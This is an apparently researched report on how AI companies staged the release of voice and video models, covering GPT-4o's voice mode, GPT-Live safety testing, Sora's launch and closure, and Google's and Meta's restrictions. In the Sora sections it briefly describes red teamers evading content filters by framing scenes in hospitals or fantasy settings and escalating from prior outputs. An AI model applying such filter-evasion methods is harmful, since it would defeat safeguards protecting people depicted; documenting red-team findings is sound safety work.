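In late June 2024 OpenAI postponed the promised test of the new voice mode by a month, saying it needed to improve the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content and to prepare its infrastructure for millions of users. It released the mode, now called Advanced Voice Mode, to a small group of subscribers on 30 July. In late September, after most subscribers had waited about four and a half months, OpenAI opened it to all Plus and Team subscribers, though not at first in the European Union or the UK.

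OpenAI's formal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, did not require this wait. Under the framework, OpenAI rated each model for severe risks in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, the model's ability to act autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It could release a model only if every rating was "medium" or lower after safeguards. On 13 May, OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" overall both before and after safeguards, so the model already qualified for release. OpenAI later wrote in the system card that voice did not meaningfully increase the risks that the framework covered. Imitation, speaker identification and unfounded guesses lay outside the four areas. OpenAI delayed the voice mode without publishing a threshold for any of them, so outsiders could not tell what results would be good enough to end the delay.

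### The dispute over "Sky"

OpenAI used only preset voices partly to avoid reproducing a real person's voice without consent. Within days of the GPT-4o demonstration, it was in a dispute over Sky, the preset used in the demonstration. ChatGPT had offered Sky since September 2023. Many listeners thought it sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an AI companion in the 2013 film *Her*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, encouraged the comparison by posting the single word "her" on the day of the demonstration.

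OpenAI suspended Sky on 20 May. Johansson said the same day that Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice ChatGPT and that she had declined. She added that he had contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration. OpenAI replied that Sky was the natural voice of a different actress, whom it had cast before approaching Johansson.

OpenAI's timetable is consistent with this reply, since casting began in May 2023. But the order of events doesn't show whether anyone at OpenAI liked the actress's voice because it resembled Johansson's, or whether the company later took advantage of the resemblance. OpenAI launched Advanced Voice Mode without the Sky voice.

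The dispute exposed a gap in the safeguards. GPT-4o's classifier checks only that the output matches an approved voice, such as Sky, and not whether that voice resembles somebody else's. Detecting a resemblance would take a filter more like the no-go list that OpenAI had proposed for Voice Engine two months earlier. It would be hard to decide how similar is too similar, because a working actress may naturally sound like a more famous one.

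### Developers and live video

Outside experts were still red teaming the API version of GPT-4o in August 2024. On 1 October, OpenAI released a public beta of the Realtime API, which let developers build live spoken conversations into their own products. The API again offered only preset voices.

Live video took longer. OpenAI began adding it to Advanced Voice Mode on 12 December 2024, letting subscribers talk about what their phone's camera showed or share their screen. This was seven months after the company demonstrated the feature and almost six months after red teamers finished testing video prompts in the app. Any of the three reasons OpenAI gave in May for holding back audio and video could explain the extra time. Video also adds a privacy problem, because a camera can capture bystanders who have not consented.

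### GPT-Live

OpenAI took a very different approach with GPT-Live, its next generation of ChatGPT voices, which it announced on 8 July 2026 and began releasing to ChatGPT users worldwide the same day. Subscribers got GPT-Live-1 and free users got a smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini. More than 150 million people a week were already using ChatGPT's voice and dictation features, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026).

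Advanced Voice Mode had to wait for the user to stop talking, and could mistake a pause for the end of a turn. GPT-Live is "full-duplex", meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. It decides many times a second whether to speak, wait or interrupt, and passes difficult questions to a text model while continuing the conversation. In OpenAI's comparisons, people preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode 75.7% of the time, according to *One model talks another one thinks*.

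Some people had tried GPT-Live before OpenAI announced it. In *Introducing GPT‑Live*, the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) mentions having had preview access in the iPhone app for "a few weeks". OpenAI had publicised GPT-4o's voice months before most people could use it, but it kept the GPT-Live preview quiet. As a result, the public didn't have a long wait, but outsiders also didn't know that a more lifelike voice was coming.

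Even so, OpenAI did not release everything at once. Users could choose from nine preset voices but could not add their own. GPT-Live did not support live video or screen sharing at launch, so users who wanted them had to switch to an older voice mode. OpenAI said it was working on both features but did not say why it had left them out. The reason may have been the new design rather than caution, since OpenAI still offered both through the older model.

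Developers also had to wait for GPT-Live-1, which reached the API on 10 September, two months after it reached ChatGPT. In May, OpenAI had given them GPT-Realtime-2, a model for spoken conversations, and the separate models GPT-Realtime-Translate and GPT-Realtime-Whisper, according to Reuters' *OpenAI unveils three audio models for real-time voice tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) gives a price of five cents a minute for GPT-Live-1 and says that the model can now handle telephone calls, such as restaurant bookings. Unlike ChatGPT users, who choose to talk to an AI, people who answer these calls may not know that they are talking to one, so the business using the model has to tell them.

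### From users' recordings to test cases

By July 2026 OpenAI had two years of experience with Advanced Voice Mode, and it used some of its users' voice conversations to test GPT-Live. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes the process. The company started with recordings from users who had agreed to share them to improve its models. It checked that each user had not since opted out or deleted the conversation, removed unsuitable material and took steps to strip out personal information. It then transcribed the audio, generated GPT-Live's response and judged whether it was safe.

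For each category, OpenAI built the test around cases where Advanced Voice Mode (AVM) had not yet given ideal answers. It also wrote a second set of prompts based on its safety policies, aimed at rare and difficult cases, and converted them to speech. The table compares GPT-Live-1 with the latest version of the model behind AVM. Higher scores are safer, and the maximum is 1.

| Category | AVM, users' prompts | GPT-Live-1, users' prompts | AVM, synthetic prompts | GPT-Live-1, synthetic prompts |
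|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Hate | not reported | not reported | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | not reported | not reported | 0.61 | 0.97 |

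GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini both did much better on requests for help with illicit behaviour, and the mini model improved from 0.60 to 0.94 on users' prompts. Two scores on users' prompts fell slightly. GPT-Live-1 fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on emotional reliance (users becoming dependent on the AI), and GPT-Live-1 mini fell from 0.97 to 0.95 on sexual content. OpenAI says neither fall is statistically significant.

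The way OpenAI chose the cases probably makes the new models look better than they are. If two models are equally safe overall but fail on different prompts, a test made up mostly of prompts that the first handled badly will give the second a higher score, because it leaves out many of the second model's failures. This effect is unlikely to explain all of a rise from 0.60 to 0.94, but it could explain some of the smaller gains. It also makes the result for emotional reliance more worrying, since GPT-Live-1 scored no better than the old model on a test that should have favoured it.

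On the synthetic prompts, by contrast, GPT-Live-1's score for emotional reliance rose from 0.72 to 0.91. If OpenAI had used only those prompts, it might have concluded that it had made good progress. The company says the results differ because real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and because some users persistently try to steer the model towards unsafe answers. Dependence on a companion seems especially hard to capture in a single invented prompt, because each message may be harmless on its own.

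So the earlier release gave OpenAI evidence that its staff could not easily have invented, but that evidence was incomplete. People who share their recordings may differ from those who don't. For example, someone who confides in ChatGPT every night may be especially reluctant to let a company use the audio. OpenAI also deliberately chose difficult cases, so the scores don't show how often GPT-Live gives unsafe answers in ordinary use. The company said it would monitor emotional reliance after launch.

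Red teamers again tested the model, including an early version without safety training. They paid attention to scams, impersonation and users who sounded like children. Unlike GPT-4o, GPT-Live followed OpenAI's policies on voice cloning and impersonation from the start, so OpenAI concentrated on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. For the public version, OpenAI added a system that checks both sides of the conversation in real time. It can steer or interrupt an answer, play a spoken safety message, show sources of support on screen or, in more serious cases, end the call.

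OpenAI released an updated model, GPT-Live-1.1, to ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers on 15 October and to API customers on 19 November, according to *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026) in the Liberty Times (自由時報), a Taiwanese newspaper. It pronounces several languages better and keeps a more consistent voice when it switches between them. It still cannot take images or video directly, so developers have to connect it to another model to handle those inputs. OpenAI lists a separate system card for the update on its *Deployment safety* page.

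### Who can create a voice in autumn 2026

OpenAI now offers API customers two ways to create a custom voice, with very different conditions. According to OpenAI's developer guide, any API customer can create a voice for GPT-Live from a written description, such as a calm adult with a mid-range pitch and an American accent, without providing a recording or proof of consent. Each organisation can save up to 100 such voices. Customers may not create children's voices or request imitations of a named person or a fictional character, and they must tell listeners that the speech is AI-generated.

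Only eligible customers can clone a voice from a recording, and they have to apply through OpenAI's sales team. An approved customer then uploads two recordings. In the first, the speaker reads a fixed sentence saying that they own the voice and consent to OpenAI using it to create a synthetic voice. OpenAI provides this sentence in 16 languages and rejects any recording that changes the wording. The second recording is a sample of up to 60 seconds for the model to copy. OpenAI compares the two recordings and refuses the request if they come from different people. An organisation can create at most 20 voices this way.

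The consent recording is a version of the first safeguard that OpenAI proposed in March 2024. It stops a customer from cloning somebody's voice using only a podcast or voicemail, because few people have recorded the exact sentence required. A fraudster could use another company's cloning tool to generate that sentence in the victim's voice, and Tang and Groh's tests suggest that software that compares speakers may well accept the clone. But a fraudster with such a tool can already imitate the victim and gains little by copying the voice again at OpenAI. The sales process is a further obstacle, because customers must deal with OpenAI's staff before uploading anything.

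The guide does not mention the second safeguard, the no-go list, although OpenAI could run such a filter without describing it there. The list would help most with voices made from descriptions. Customers may not name a celebrity, but they can describe an accent, pitch, texture and pace, and adjust one quality at a time until they like the result. That voice could resemble a famous person's even if nobody had recorded that person, which is what Johansson's supporters believed had happened with Sky. OpenAI could at least point to an actress and a casting process to show where Sky's voice came from, while a customer who typed a description would have only the text.

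The consent rule is also a problem for some of the people OpenAI used to show the value of cloning. The young patient in Rhode Island had lost her fluent speech, and her doctors recreated her voice from an old school video. Under the published procedure, the speaker must read the consent sentence aloud, word for word, in a voice that matches the sample. A patient who could do that would need the tool much less. OpenAI may make exceptions for hospitals, but its guide doesn't describe any.

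## How did OpenAI release Sora, and what followed?

OpenAI offers voice cloning only to approved customers, but in 2025 it released a video app that let users copy the faces and voices of friends who gave permission. The app ran on the second version of Sora, a video model that OpenAI first showed in February 2024 and limited to testers for most of that year. OpenAI closed the app in April 2026.

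### The preview

OpenAI's announcement of 15 February 2024, *Sora*, included clips that the model had made from written prompts. Sora could generate up to a minute of video. Like Voice Engine, it starts with noise and removes it step by step. It processes many frames at once, which helps it keep a person's appearance the same when they leave the picture and come back. The early model made obvious physical mistakes, such as showing someone bite into a cookie without leaving a mark.

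At first, OpenAI let only red teamers and some visual artists, designers and film-makers use Sora. It said it was showing Sora early to get feedback from outsiders and to give the public a sense of what was coming. It also said that once Sora was in a product, a filter would reject prompts asking for a celebrity's likeness or for other people's intellectual property.

OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), published in December, reports that more than 300 early users in over 60 countries made more than 500,000 requests over nine months, or roughly 1,700 each. It also reports that red teamers in nine countries examined more than 15,000 generated videos while testing successive versions of the product from September to December. Other red teamers had tested a version without the product's safeguards early in the year. OpenAI therefore had far more evidence about how artists would use Sora than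 about how a determined abuser would.

The red teamers mostly gave OpenAI reasons to tighten its safeguards. They could get sexual content past the filters by setting a scene in a hospital or a fantasy world. They could also start each attempt from the most worrying video of the previous one, until they had something no single prompt would produce. OpenAI adjusted its filters and lists of blocked words in response.

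The artists gave OpenAI reasons to loosen Sora's safeguards. They said that a visible watermark got in the way of their work, so OpenAI let paying users download videos without one. Those files still carried C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of a file's origin that viewers can't see while watching. OpenAI also concluded that Sora would need to allow more than ChatGPT did on sensitive subjects, because film-makers have legitimate reasons to depict them.

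### The artists' protest

On 26 November 2024, some of the artists put up a page on Hugging Face that let anyone use Sora. They shared their access, not the model itself. *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (The Decoder, 2024) reports that developer Tibor Blaho examined the code and found that it sent requests to OpenAI's API. OpenAI could therefore end the leak by suspending early access for all the artists, which it did after three hours. By then the public had made 217 videos, according to *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (Elwes, 2024).

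In the open letter *DEAR CORPORATE AI OVERLORDS*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues complained that hundreds of artists were finding bugs and giving feedback without pay for a company valued at $150 billion. OpenAI planned to screen films by a few of them, chosen through a competition, for compensation the artists called minimal. It also required artists to get its approval before sharing any video. The artists believed that OpenAI mainly wanted to use their reputations to advertise Sora as a tool for artists, which they called "art washing". They said they did not object to AI in art.

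An OpenAI spokesperson replied that participation was voluntary and that artists had no obligation to give feedback or even use the tool (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*). The company said that hundreds of artists had helped it prioritize features and safeguards, and that it would keep supporting them with free access, grants and events. According to The Decoder, it required artists only to use Sora responsibly and not share confidential details during development.

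This reply doesn't answer the artists' complaints about pay and publicity, since someone can volunteer for a bad deal. The reported statements also don't address the approval rule. If testers need a developer's permission to share a product's output, the public will probably see its successes and few of its faults.

### The December 2024 release

OpenAI released Sora on 9 December to ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers, less than two weeks after the protest. It excluded people under 18 and everyone in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, according to its announcement, *Sora is here* (2024). Plus subscribers could make up to 50 low-resolution videos a month, each no longer than 20 seconds. So many people tried to join that OpenAI temporarily stopped creating new accounts, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people*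 (2024).

The most important restriction was on uploads showing real people. Sora could animate a photograph, so a user could have used a colleague's picture to make them appear to do almost anything. The early artists valued this feature, but OpenAI gave it only to a small group of testers, monitored them closely and barred them from uploading pictures of children. For all users, OpenAI used software to remove public figures' names from prompts and to rewrite requests for the style of a living artist.

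Unlike with live speech, OpenAI could check a whole video before the user saw any of it, but this extra check sometimes added little. When OpenAI tested about 200 prohibited requests for nudity or suggestive content, its filters stopped 97.25% before generation, and checking the finished videos raised the total to 97.59%.

OpenAI accepted many false alarms in order to block realistic images of children. Its classifier caught 1,555 of 1,589 such images, but it also flagged 323 of 1,050 cartoons and other fictional images, which the rules allowed.

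### Sora 2 and the cameo

OpenAI launched Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. The new model added dialogue and sound effects. OpenAI also built a social app around it, where people made ten-second clips and scrolled through an endless feed of them. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), all company staff had been using the app for a week.

OpenAI published much less about its testing of Sora 2 than about its testing of the first Sora. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) says that external red teamers tried the model but not how many, and it describes nothing like the artists' programme. The company tested its safeguards with thousands of hostile prompts. The share of unsafe videos that the safeguards blocked ranged from 95.1% for violence and gore to 99.7% for self-harm. The results cover six categories, which do not include copyrighted characters or dead public figures.

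OpenAI was more careful with living people. To appear in a video, a person first had to make a "cameo" by recording their face and voice in the app, which also verified their identity. They chose who could use the cameo and could see every video containing their likeness, including other people's unpublished drafts. They could delete any of these videos or withdraw permission altogether. OpenAI blocked videos of living people who had not made a cameo, including celebrities, and did not accept uploaded videos or realistic photographs of people.

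With a cameo, the person in the video gives consent, whereas most other permission systems rely on the word of the person making the video. But cameos could protect people only when users followed the rules. Field (2025), in *OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama*, reported allegations that users had already found ways to make close likenesses of people without permission and had used them for threats.

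### How fast access grew

At launch, people needed an invitation to use Sora and had to be in the United States or Canada. On the same day, OpenAI listed the invitations in the system card as a safety measure, part of iterative deployment, and said in the announcement that they would ensure people joined with their friends. These aims conflict to some extent, because a developer that wants to watch a small group carefully would not normally want each member to bring in several more.

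The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to BGR's *Sora Gets Character Cameos, Invite-Free Access, And Expands To New Markets* (2025). It probably had fewer users than downloads, because anyone in the two countries could download the app and wait inside it for access. The growth still surprised OpenAI. Sam Altman told reporters on 6 October, "We thought we could slow down the ramp; that didn't happen." The invitations limited only who could make videos, since users reposted them on other social networks, where anybody could watch.

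Outside developers got a preview of Sora 2 through the API the same day, less than a week after the launch. The API's rules were in some ways stricter than the app's had been. Flora, a company that offered the model to its customers, wrote in *Sora 2 Now Live* (2025) that the API rejected copyrighted characters, all real people and any uploaded image with a human face. But OpenAI had promised visible watermarks only on videos downloaded from its own app and website. According to Field, Altman gave no specific answer when reporters asked how the company would handle safeguards in the API.

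On 29 October OpenAI dropped the invitations in the United States, Canada, Japan and South Korea, describing this as a limited-time offer.

### The rules that changed

OpenAI launched Sora 2 with looser rules than the first Sora had on some subjects and stricter rules on others, and revised several of them within weeks.

| Subject | First Sora, December 2024 | Sora 2 at launch, 30 September 2025 | Later change |
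|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded photos of real people | Open to a small pilot group | Blocked | Open by 23 March 2026 to users who declared that the people shown had consented |
| Living public figures | Names removed from prompts | Blocked without a cameo | Written limits on how others could use a cameo, by 5 October 2025 |
| Dead public figures | No separate rule described | Allowed | Martin Luther King Jr. blocked on 16 October 2025, with a right for other estates to object |
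| Copyrighted characters | Filters for other people's content | Allowed unless the owner opted out | Owners' choice, promised on 3 October 2025 |

OpenAI reversed its copyright policy first. It had told talent agencies and studios only in the week or so before the launch that copyright owners would have to opt out, according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI's New Video Generator Would Require Copyright Owners to Opt Out* (2025). Within days of the launch, people were sharing videos of SpongeBob SquarePants as a Nazi and Pikachu as a criminal. Three days after the launch, Altman promised in *Sora update #1* to give owners control "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", including the power to forbid any use of their characters. He also offered to share revenue with owners who allowed their characters to be used.

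By 8 October, users were complaining that the new restrictions meant they could hardly generate anything without an error message about a violation, as 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reported.

The dispute over dead public figures took longer to resolve. OpenAI's block on public figures evidently did not cover dead ones, and users made videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Malcolm X and many others. Some showed Martin Luther King Jr. robbing a grocery store or making racist remarks. His daughter Bernice King and Robin Williams's daughter Zelda publicly asked people to stop. On 16 October OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had blocked videos of him, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025).

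OpenAI defended depicting dead public figures on free speech grounds but accepted that families should have the final say. Fortune (2025) reported that representatives of other public figures could ask OpenAI not to use their likeness. The dead still had weaker protection than the living, because Sora required a living person's consent but allowed a dead person's likeness until someone with authority objected. That may be defensible for people who died centuries ago and have no close relatives to hurt, but it is harder to defend for someone like Robin Williams, who died in 2014.

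Many users were happy to let strangers use their likeness but didn't want it to say offensive things. Altman had expected people to make their cameos either public or private, and OpenAI hadn't offered this kind of control. By 5 October users could add written instructions, such as a ban on political videos or on a particular word.

OpenAI kept adding features to Sora, and in late October it let users turn pets and objects into reusable characters, as eWeek's *OpenAI Brings Character Cameos to Sora* describes. Cameo, a company that sells personal videos by celebrities, had just sued over the name of Sora's likeness feature, which OpenAI later renamed "characters". In November the American consumer group Public Citizen demanded that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2 altogether, according to Fortune (2025).

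The last known change weakened the consent system. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), published on 23 March, says that users could upload photographs of family and friends after declaring that those people agreed. OpenAI applied tighter content filters to videos made from these photographs than to cameos, and watermarked them whenever users shared them. But the person in the photograph no longer had to do anything, or even know about the video, so a bully could make one by falsely declaring that the person had agreed.

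### Could the first artists have found these problems?

The artists who tested Sora in 2024 were well placed to judge whether it was useful for making films, and they complained, as one would expect, about watermarks and blocked subjects. They were less likely to discover how videos would spread, because OpenAI approved each one before it left the programme. They also tested an older model in a different product with no cameos or social feed, so OpenAI could not have learned from them how people would feel about letting strangers use their faces in videos.

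OpenAI could have found the copyright problem without a large public release or even a pilot, because anyone at the company could have typed "SpongeBob" and seen what came out. The company had promised in February 2024 to reject such prompts, and it warned studios about the new policy before the launch, so it clearly knew that Sora 2 could generate their characters. By Altman's account, the reaction surprised the company. He said that people had responded differently to the videos than to the idea of them, and that video had felt more different from still images than people expected. This is plausible, but OpenAI could have shown the studios sample videos and waited for their answer.

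OpenAI could have done the same for people who had died. It would probably have learned most of what it heard in October from a few conversations with families and estates, without the public having to see the videos first.

OpenAI's week-long staff trial apparently didn't uncover the demand for finer control of cameos, though a staff trial might have. Colleagues have to work together, so they are perhaps unlikely to make each other's cameos say offensive things. Strangers are less careful, so finding this problem probably did require a fairly open release, though perhaps to thousands of people rather than hundreds of thousands.

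OpenAI learned other things only because the app was popular. Users each made far more videos than the company had expected, often for a few friends in a group chat. Tutorials on removing the watermark appeared within days.

Altman also defended the launch on broader grounds. He said that OpenAI would soon lose its lead in video and that competitors would release models without its safeguards, so it should use the time to show people that they could no longer trust what they saw. In his view, the public ignores OpenAI's warnings and pays attention only to its products. If so, even a well-run small pilot could not have convinced the public. This argument supports releasing convincing videos with clear labels, but it doesn't justify including other companies' characters or other people's dead parents.

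### The closure

On 24 March 2026, the day after publishing its account of Sora's safeguards, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the product. It closed the app and website on 26 April and set 24 September as the end date for the API, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

OpenAI said it wanted to narrow its focus and free up staff and computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. Sora used a lot of computing power when every leading AI company was short of it, and OpenAI was prioritizing business products as competition from Anthropic and Google increased. Downloads of the app were also down 45% by January. The research team would continue to work on simulating the physical world, which OpenAI hoped would help with robotics.

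Disney had agreed to license more than 200 of its characters for AI video and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The agreement was the most prominent result of Altman's attempt to turn a copyright dispute into a business. Both plans ended when OpenAI shut down Sora. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that no money had changed hands.

What Sora cost OpenAI is hard to estimate. Altman wrote in October that OpenAI would "have to somehow make money for video generation", but a few days later he told reporters that making a profit on Sora was not among his ten biggest concerns. Sherwood News treated the API's prices as a first clue to the cost of generating video, but they are weak evidence because a company can price a new service well above or below what it spends.

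None of the reasons OpenAI gave for closing Sora concerned safety, and its actions don't suggest a hidden safety motive. It had just described a looser rule on photographs, and it planned to keep the API open for five months after the app closed. A company that had found Sora too dangerous would more likely have tightened the rules and closed the app and the API together.

User wellbeing was another possible reason for the closure. At the launch, Altman had written that if most users, looking back after six months, did not feel that Sora had made their lives better, OpenAI would change the service or, failing that, discontinue it. The blogger Reece (2026) pointed out that the closure came almost exactly six months later, but attributed it to Sora being a distraction and too expensive to run. OpenAI had promised to poll users about their wellbeing, but did not mention any results in its reported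 explanation for the closure.

Closing the app stopped people from making new videos with it, but existing videos remained in circulation. Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights organisation Witness, argued that people had learned from six months of Sora to doubt whatever appeared in their feeds, from comedy to footage of the conflict in Iran. "The consequences will reverberate even if the app is gone," he said, in remarks republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Any such effect would be difficult to measure, and Sora was not the only source of convincing fakes by then. Altman had wanted people to learn much the same lesson as a form of preparation, but Gregory considered it harmful.

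Later in 2026, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company intended to bring the model back. Reece had guessed in March that it might return without the social app. A version for professional film-makers would again serve the kind of user OpenAI had chosen in February 2024, and avoid many of the problems of letting the public make videos of each other.

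## How have Google, Meta and Microsoft held back audio and video models?

More than a year before OpenAI previewed Sora, Google had a model that made short videos from written prompts. It published a detailed paper and sample clips but did not release the model. Meta and Microsoft did the same with speech models. All three companies later sold or gave away related technology, usually with limits on who could use it or whose face and voice it could copy.

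### Google's unreleased models

In October 2022, Google researchers described Imagen Video, a chain of seven diffusion models that made a small, jerky clip and then added frames and detail to produce about five seconds of high-definition video. The researchers warned that people could use such a model to make fake, hateful or explicit content. In internal trials, their filters removed much of the explicit and violent material, but the model had also learned social biases from its training data, which were harder to detect. The researchers decided not to release the model or its code until they had reduced these problems. They did not say how much improvement would be enough, and Google never released Imagen Video itself.

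In January 2023, Google published research on MusicLM, a model that turned written descriptions into music. To test whether it copied its training data, the researchers gave it the openings of pieces from that data and compared its continuations with the originals. Exact copies were extremely rare, and about 1% of the continuations approximately matched the original. The researchers wrote that they had no plans to release the model at that point. Less than four months later, Google opened a waitlist for a public test. Users received two versions of each piece and could mark the better one, which gave Google data to improve the model. The test version blocked requests to imitate named artists or produce vocals. Those limits addressed the imitation of singers more directly than the copying the researchers had measured.

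In November 2023 Google let about 100 American YouTube creators use its next music model, Lyria, to make 30-second soundtracks with AI versions of nine artists' voices. The artists, who included Charli XCX, John Legend and T-Pain, had all agreed to take part. By May 2025 YouTube creators and Google's business customers could use a successor, Lyria 2, but it made instrumental music and did not offer the artists' voices.

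Google took longer to release video models. It announced Veo in May 2024, offering it to selected creators and asking everyone else to join a waitlist. It announced Veo 2 that December, a week after OpenAI released Sora, and again used a waitlist. Subscribers to Google's paid Gemini plan got Veo 2 in April 2025, 11 months after Google announced the original Veo.

Google released Veo 3, which added speech and sound effects, in May 2025. It had no waitlist, but Google at first limited consumer access to Americans on its AI Ultra plan, which then cost $250 a month. By the end of July, Google had opened Veo 3 to subscribers on a much cheaper plan and made it generally available to cloud customers. Google took about ten weeks to widen access to a model that could generate talking people, after taking most of a year to do the same for silent video.

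### Worlds that users can steer

Google has been more cautious with its Genie series of world models. A world model generates an environment the user can move through, producing each new frame in response to their actions. When Google showed Genie 2 in December 2024, the blogger Willison (2024) described it as research with "nothing we can play with". By contrast, anyone with the Chrome browser could try Oasis, a cruder world model from the companies Decart and Etched that imitated the game Minecraft.

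Google announced the next version, Genie 3, on 5 August 2025 (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025). It ran at 24 frames a second and could retain what a place looked like for about a minute. Google gave access only to "a small cohort of academics and creators", explaining that the model's open-ended, real-time operation created new safety problems. That explanation is plausible because the user keeps steering the model and, as with live speech, the developer has no finished recording to check in advance.

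On 29 January 2026, nearly six months later, Google opened Genie 3 to adult AI Ultra subscribers in the United States through a web app called Project Genie. Google limited each world to 60 seconds, according to *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026). It also left out some features it had demonstrated in August, such as letting users change a world by typing an instruction while they explored it. Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Rolls Out Project Genie* attributed the time limit to the model's heavy use of computing power. Google said it wanted to learn how people would use world models, and Bellan (2026), in *I built marshmallow castles in Google’s new AI world generator*, wrote that Google was also gathering training data.

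Google moved much faster with Genie 4, which it announced on 27 October 2026 (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*). The model can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, and generates sound, including conversations between characters. According to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds* (Gangwar, 2026), only trusted testers could use it at first, and Ultra subscribers and some early-access developers were to follow within weeks.

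Eligible Ultra subscribers got access to Genie 4 on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026). They could change the world mid-session from the first day. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan could join a waitlist, according to a report on a Japanese news site (らぼまる, *Genie 4、Google AI Ultra対象ユーザーに提供開始*, 2026). On 19 November, Google opened the model to anyone with a paid developer account through the Gemini API (Google, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026). Google had limited the model to testers 23 days earlier.

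Three weeks is little time to study a new capability, but Genie 4 was not entirely new, and Google had already watched subscribers use Genie 3 for almost ten months. Google would have learned less from this about spoken dialogue, which Genie 3 did not have.

### Whose face and voice can Gemini Omni use?

Google has kept tighter control over real people's voices than over video in general. Its Gemini Omni model, launched on 19 May 2026, creates and edits videos from any mixture of text, pictures, sound and video. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni*, all paying subscribers could use it immediately, and people making short videos on YouTube could do so for free.

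Google held back speech editing from all Omni users. They could ask the model to change what happened in a video they had filmed, but not what someone said in it. Google said it was still testing the feature to understand how to offer it responsibly, but gave no release date and no standard the feature had to meet. Google DeepMind's *Creating your prompts* mentions that evaluations and red teaming informed decisions about the model. The caution is understandable. A genuine recording of a politician with one altered sentence could be more convincing than an invented video, because the background, gestures and most of the words would be real.

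To make a video in their own voice, users create an avatar, a digital copy of themselves. Google's *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps* says this is available only to adults with a paid plan, and not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. The account owner scans a code with a phone and records their face and voice, with nobody else in view or talking in the background. They have to turn their head on request and, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model*, read a series of numbers aloud. These steps are hard to complete with an old photograph or voicemail. Google's *Create, use & manage your avatar* says Google may use the recordings, sometimes with human reviewers, to verify that a real person is giving permission.

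Only the account owner can then use the avatar. This rule is stricter than the one for Sora's cameos, which people could share, but it rules out some harmless uses, such as one relative making a video of the family.

Faces have weaker protection than voices. Google tells Gemini users that avatars are optional and that they can continue uploading their own photos. Uploading a photo doesn't require a recording of the person in it turning their head or reading numbers. The avatar check can confirm that the people who complete it have consented, but it can't protect someone whose picture another user already has.

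### Meta: Voicebox and Movie Gen

Meta had built a speech editor, Voicebox, three years before Google withheld Omni's speech editing. Meta trained Voicebox, which it announced in June 2023, to fill gaps in recordings using the transcript and the surrounding sound. This training also let it replace a misspoken word, remove a dog's bark by regenerating the speech it obscured, or read a new sentence in a voice from a two-second sample. Meta published the paper but withheld the model and code because of possible misuse. It also described a classifier that could distinguish Voicebox's output from real speech.

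That same month, Meta released the weights of MusicGen, an audio model that makes music from written descriptions. This suggests that Meta was mainly worried about impersonation, not about publishing audio models in general.

In November 2023 Meta released a public demo of Audiobox, a successor to Voicebox. Users who wanted to use their own voice had to read aloud a sentence that changed rapidly, which made it harder to play an existing recording of someone else. Meta barred residents of Illinois and Texas, which have laws on biometric data, and offered the underlying model only to selected speech researchers. It also released the weights of SeamlessExpressive, a translation model that preserves a speaker's vocal style, to people who requested them under a non-commercial licence. SeamlessExpressive had some of the same ability as Voicebox, which Meta had withheld less than six months earlier.

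By August 2025 Meta was using voice copying in a mass-market product. Creators on Facebook and Instagram could have their videos translated between English and Spanish in an imitation of their own voice. As with Google's avatars, the feature normally copied the voice of the person who chose to use it.

Meta gave a different reason for withholding Movie Gen, a set of video and sound models it announced in October 2024. Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, wrote that it was too expensive and slow to become a product soon. Movie Gen could make 16-second videos, edit existing ones and put a person from a single photograph into a new scene. Two weeks after the announcement, Meta announced a trial with the horror film company Blumhouse, in which film-makers including Casey Affleck and Aneesh Chaganty used clips from the models in short films. Like OpenAI's work with artists, the trial was unlikely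 to reveal much about misuse.

Meta first offered the public a limited form of video editing. In June 2025, users in the United States and more than a dozen other countries could alter ten seconds of video with one of about 50 preset instructions, such as changing the clothes or lighting. Meta's staff could test every preset in advance, which would be impossible if users typed their own instructions.

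Meta's restriction to presets ended in September 2025, when it launched Vibes, a feed of AI videos where users could write their own prompts. Meta had held back its own video model for almost a year, but the early version of Vibes relied partly on models that two other companies, Midjourney and Black Forest Labs, were already selling.

### Microsoft's research models

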